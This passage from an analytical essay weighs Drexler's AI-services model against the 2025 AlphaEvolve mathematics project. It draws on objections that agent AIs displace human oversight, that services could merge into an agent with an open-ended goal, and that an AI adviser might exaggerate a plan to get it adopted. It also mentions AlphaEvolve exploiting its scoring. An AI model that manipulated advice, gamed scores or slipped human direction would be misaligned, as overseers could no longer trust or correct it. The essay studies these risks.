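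A single example proves that such an arrangement is possible, but not that it is common or will last. Drexler needs more than possibility because he offers his model partly as a description of how AI is developing and partly as advice on how to develop it. The advice is of little use if people who follow it soon lose out to people who build autonomous agents.

The second premise also doesn't fully support the words "highly capable". AlphaEvolve's improvements were mostly small, and the mathematicians thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The 2025 project therefore shows firm human control over a moderately capable system. The stronger systems that followed are better evidence of capability, but people contributed less to their methods.

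### Control by choice or by default

AlphaEvolve could not choose its own goals, so the mathematicians may have kept the strategic decisions only because the system could not make them. If so, the case is weak evidence that people would keep those decisions when using a system that could.

Drexler could reply that this is how a service is supposed to work. He wants capability to come from systems built for bounded tasks, and a system that can't pick its own goals is easier to direct. AlphaEvolve's inability to pick its own goals was also partly a design decision. Google's Gemini models can suggest research problems, as the literature-search pipeline did with difference bases. Engineers could have connected a pipeline like that directly to AlphaEvolve and let it work on whatever problems the pipeline suggested.

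There is no sign, however, that the team considered such an arrangement and rejected it. When Georgiev and colleagues discuss giving the system more to do, they favour it. They want it to choose its own search settings, and they imagine a future version that finds a construction and then automatically writes a formal proof of it. Neither change would let the system make strategic decisions, but the team seems to have been glad to delegate when it could.

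The objection doesn't refute the conclusion as a claim about what is possible, because people who build a limit into a system control it in that respect. But the case can't show that people would keep making the strategic decisions themselves if a system could make them well.

### Pressure to hand over decisions

Some people have proposed making advanced AI safe by building only tool AIs. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agent AIs will outcompete them. In this essay, a tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI takes the action itself.

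Part of the argument is about speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The same arithmetic applies to AlphaEvolve. If a mathematician takes three hours to prepare a problem and the run takes nine, removing the mathematician would save a quarter of the time. If the run became ten times faster, it would take 54 minutes, and removing the mathematician would then make the whole process more than four times as fast. Users therefore gain more from leaving people out as the system gets faster. Human time, rather than computing power, already limited the number of problems the 2025 team studied.

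Branwen also describes the history of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters relied mostly on the program but still helped it win by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

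This history poses a difficulty for Drexler. He expects human decision makers to choose among excellent options, as the chess players did until their choices began to make the results worse.

Drexler answers that strategic decisions usually leave time for thought, and that even a hurried decision maker could scan a list of good options and pick one on instinct. He adds that people can approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses. US nuclear strategy, for example, provides for immediate counterstrikes, but planners revised it over decades. Drexler thinks that handing increasingly high-level decisions to AI would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so he expects leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

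His better answer is that human oversight is part of the work, because the work is meant to get people what they want. The rules of chess define winning, so everyone could see when programs had become better at choosing moves, but no rule defines which mathematical problems are worth solving. A system might predict mathematicians' interests very well, but its choices would still be subject to their judgment. The chess players let programs choose the moves but still decided what to play, and the AlphaEvolve team similarly left the search method to the system but still chose the problem.

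Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also learn more efficiently by deciding which data to examine, how long to compute and which settings to use. AlphaEvolve already does a little of this, since earlier scores determine which programs it builds on. But these are all decisions about how to pursue a goal, and a system can make them without any control over the goal itself. The argument therefore supports delegating methods much more strongly than it supports delegating strategic direction.

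### Ngo's and Shah's objections

Richard Ngo raised a different difficulty in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with Drexler. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent, because many tasks don't divide neatly. His example is his own essay, which he could write only by keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising that impression as he wrote. He doubts that separate services for understanding ideas and for writing essays could have written it, at least if people had to understand how each part worked.

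Ngo also describes how humans might stop directing AI services. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The services could then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo later compared the people who remain in such a company to a board of directors, because they could intervene but would no longer run it.

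In his summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah expects AI services to arrive before a general agent. But he points out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole have beaten systems that people assembled from parts. He therefore expects that once someone can build a single agent, it will do better than a collection of services at most tasks.

Drexler restated his alternative in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Competing AI models would propose plans and criticise one another's. People would choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks, and monitors would look for problems. He compares this to how human institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding the whole project. He thinks smarter components would improve every part of such an organisation, and that none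 of them would need an open-ended goal.

The mathematicians ran a small organisation of this kind when they passed constructions from AlphaEvolve to Deep Think and then to AlphaProof, though only one result went through all three. Later systems such as AlphaProof Nexus and Aletheia combine more of the work in one agent, as Shah would expect, but people still gave these agents the question. Single systems could therefore replace many separate services, as Shah predicts, even if their tasks can remain bounded, as Drexler argues.

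Ngo also worries that an AI coordinating many services over a long period would need a broad understanding of the world and might use the services to pursue a goal of its own. The case provides no evidence on this, because people did the coordinating in 2025. They also faced no fully automated competitor, and five months would have been a short time for one to push them out.

Together, these objections limit what can be inferred from this case more than any others. The project shows that people could direct a useful service in 2025, but it gives very little reason to expect them to keep doing so where delegation is advantageous.

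### A general model in a narrow job

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The report gave the post's author the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. One commenter goes further and argues that AI is moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

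AlphaEvolve fits neither picture well. The language model inside it is general, but the system uses it only to rewrite programs so that they score better. The team could replace an expensive model with a cheap one, or mix the two, without changing that task.

Under the services model, only the job has to be limited. Shah defines a service as something that produces results of limited scope for a particular task, using limited time and resources. AlphaEvolve meets this definition whatever else its language model can do. When Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, he likewise wrote that general capabilities can support focused roles. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened, though not refuted, his argument that one general system would be more complex to build than a collection of services.

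One safety argument for the services model, as Shah explains, is that people can work out what a service could know from the information they give it. This argument fails when the service uses a general model. The AlphaEvolve team could not work out what the language model knew from the prompt, because it may have learned in training what they left out. The limits on AlphaEvolve came from the loop around the model, so they were only as good as the prompt, the scoring function and the restrictions on what evolved programs could do.

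The case supports only the version of Drexler's AI services model in which general models perform bounded tasks, not his 2019 expectation that different services would run on substantially distinct systems.

### Answers that people can check

Mathematics is an unusually safe place to test an AI service. People can often check an answer exactly, and a wrong one usually wastes only a few hours. The system also needs no power to act in the world, and its output, such as a set of points, does nothing by itself.

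Services that produce plans raise a different problem. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a bounded service told to plan a cure for cancer could not produce a plan with catastrophic side effects. The service would finish its task when it delivered the plan, and the harm would come when somebody carried the plan out. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai worried that someone in a hurry to build a more powerful system would remove that step. Shah replied that the problem seemed easier to deal with when the dangerous goals were in the plan rather than in the service, but he couldn't really say why.

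Drexler proposes making advice more trustworthy by rewarding an AI adviser for what its plan would earn if adopted, rather than for what the plan actually earns. Suppose an adviser suggests a plan that would earn a company $10 million, and there is a 30% chance that the company will adopt it. If developers reward the adviser for actual earnings, the suggestion is worth $3 million on average, and the adviser could double its expected reward by exaggerating the plan's merits until the chance of adoption reaches 60%. Under Drexler's proposal, the figure is $10 million whatever the chance of adoption, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading anyone.

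But somebody must then estimate what the plan would earn. AlphaEvolve's scoring functions measured a finished construction within hours, and often much faster, while a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was good. Drexler also admits that competition between developers may reward appealing advice over helpful advice.

Some other fields also have fast checks. Engineers can test a scheduling rule on past data before they use it, and they can read the code. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reports that early users tried the system in logistics, semiconductors, genomics and financial services. In those fields, a high test score is weaker evidence than a valid construction is in mathematics, because real conditions may differ from the test. The inference holds for work that people can check before anyone relies on it, which includes a lot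 of engineering and science, but it doesn't extend to the strategic advice that Drexler's broader forecast is about.

### Expert and ordinary users

The four mathematicians could recognise an impossible score, find a useful construction in the literature and repair a bad scoring function. Most people could do none of these, so the project is little evidence of what would happen if they used such a system alone.

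One reply is that people rarely direct complicated services alone. Passengers don't certify aircraft, and a hospital that buys scheduling software can employ someone who understands its objectives. Experts could write and test a scoring function once, and thousands of people could use the results. AI assistants also reduced the programming that outside users needed to set up AlphaEvolve, although those users were still mathematicians.

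This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the experts. Branwen warns that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and eventually lose the skill to check it at all, like drivers who follow satellite directions without thinking. Chess grandmasters were experts too, and their expertise stopped helping once the programs were good enough. So the conclusion holds for organisations as long as they have people who can judge the output. The users in this project were all research mathematicians, so it would be rash to extend the conclusion to the public on this evidence.

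### Who ran the service

The mathematicians directed their experiments, but Google DeepMind controlled AlphaEvolve. The company built the system, employed two of the four authors and decided who else could use it.

Access has become much wider since then. Google announced the cloud version of AlphaEvolve on 9 December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). It stayed in private preview until 9 July 2026, when Google announced that all Google Cloud customers could use it (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). A customer supplies a starting algorithm and the goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for a better algorithm.

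Google has since offered some researchers help with the cost. CNA's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* reports that up to 200 European scientists will get direct access to a group of tools that includes AlphaEvolve, along with $3 million in computing credits. Split equally among 200 people, the credits would come to $15,000 each, enough to cover the model calls for about 200 runs like the overnight one on permutations. Because places are limited, whoever selects the scientists will influence which research gets done.

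Dependence on a provider is normal. Universities get their electricity from others and still control their research. Mathematicians can also check a construction without Google's help. If Google withdrew AlphaEvolve, they could turn to similar open-source systems, such as the three that Georgiev and colleagues name, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. These systems still need a language model, usually from another provider, although people can run some models themselves.

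The claim that people directed the service still holds despite the objection, because the provider's staff are people too, but the objection raises the question of which people directed it. A customer can choose only goals that the provider permits, and can use only the AI models it offers, for as long as it offers them. In the 2025 project, the users and the provider were partly the same people and wanted much the same thing, so the case doesn't show what happens when they disagree. Drexler's model needs to account for such disagreements, because if the world relied on AI services, a few companies could control most of the strategic direction.

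### What the authors mean by "autonomously"

Nearly everything outsiders know about who decided what in the 2025 project comes from Georgiev and colleagues. In their paper's abstract they use "autonomously" twice, both times about discovering constructions, but in the conclusions they credit the best results to a combination of human expertise and AlphaEvolve's computing power.

Both descriptions are accurate if "autonomously" refers to what happens during a run. AlphaEvolve wrote, tested and selected programs without help during each run, but it did not carry out a research project without help. The authors' other remarks support this reading. They mention in passing that the user suggests the problems, and they would regard it as a significant step towards "greater autonomy" if the system could choose its own search settings.

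A reader who saw only the abstract could easily think an AI system did the mathematics by itself and take the project as evidence against Drexler, while the conclusions alone might lead a reader to overlook how much of the search ran unsupervised.

The authors' interests conflict. Google benefits if people believe its product can make discoveries alone, while mathematicians may like to think that their advice was essential. Two of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which makes the admissions that the product failed without hints and used exploits more believable. The claim that AlphaEvolve did better with subject experts is easier to doubt, because it makes the people reporting it look good.

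This objection barely weakens the premise that the work was useful, since other mathematicians can examine the constructions and have already refined several. It weakens the premise about control, but only in the details. The problems came from published literature and the scoring function stayed fixed during a run, and the team could hardly be mistaken about either. But nobody outside the team can confirm how often a hint made a failing run succeed, how many runs the team abandoned, or who first thought of an idea that proved important. An independent observer who logged each decision as people made it could have settled most of these questions.
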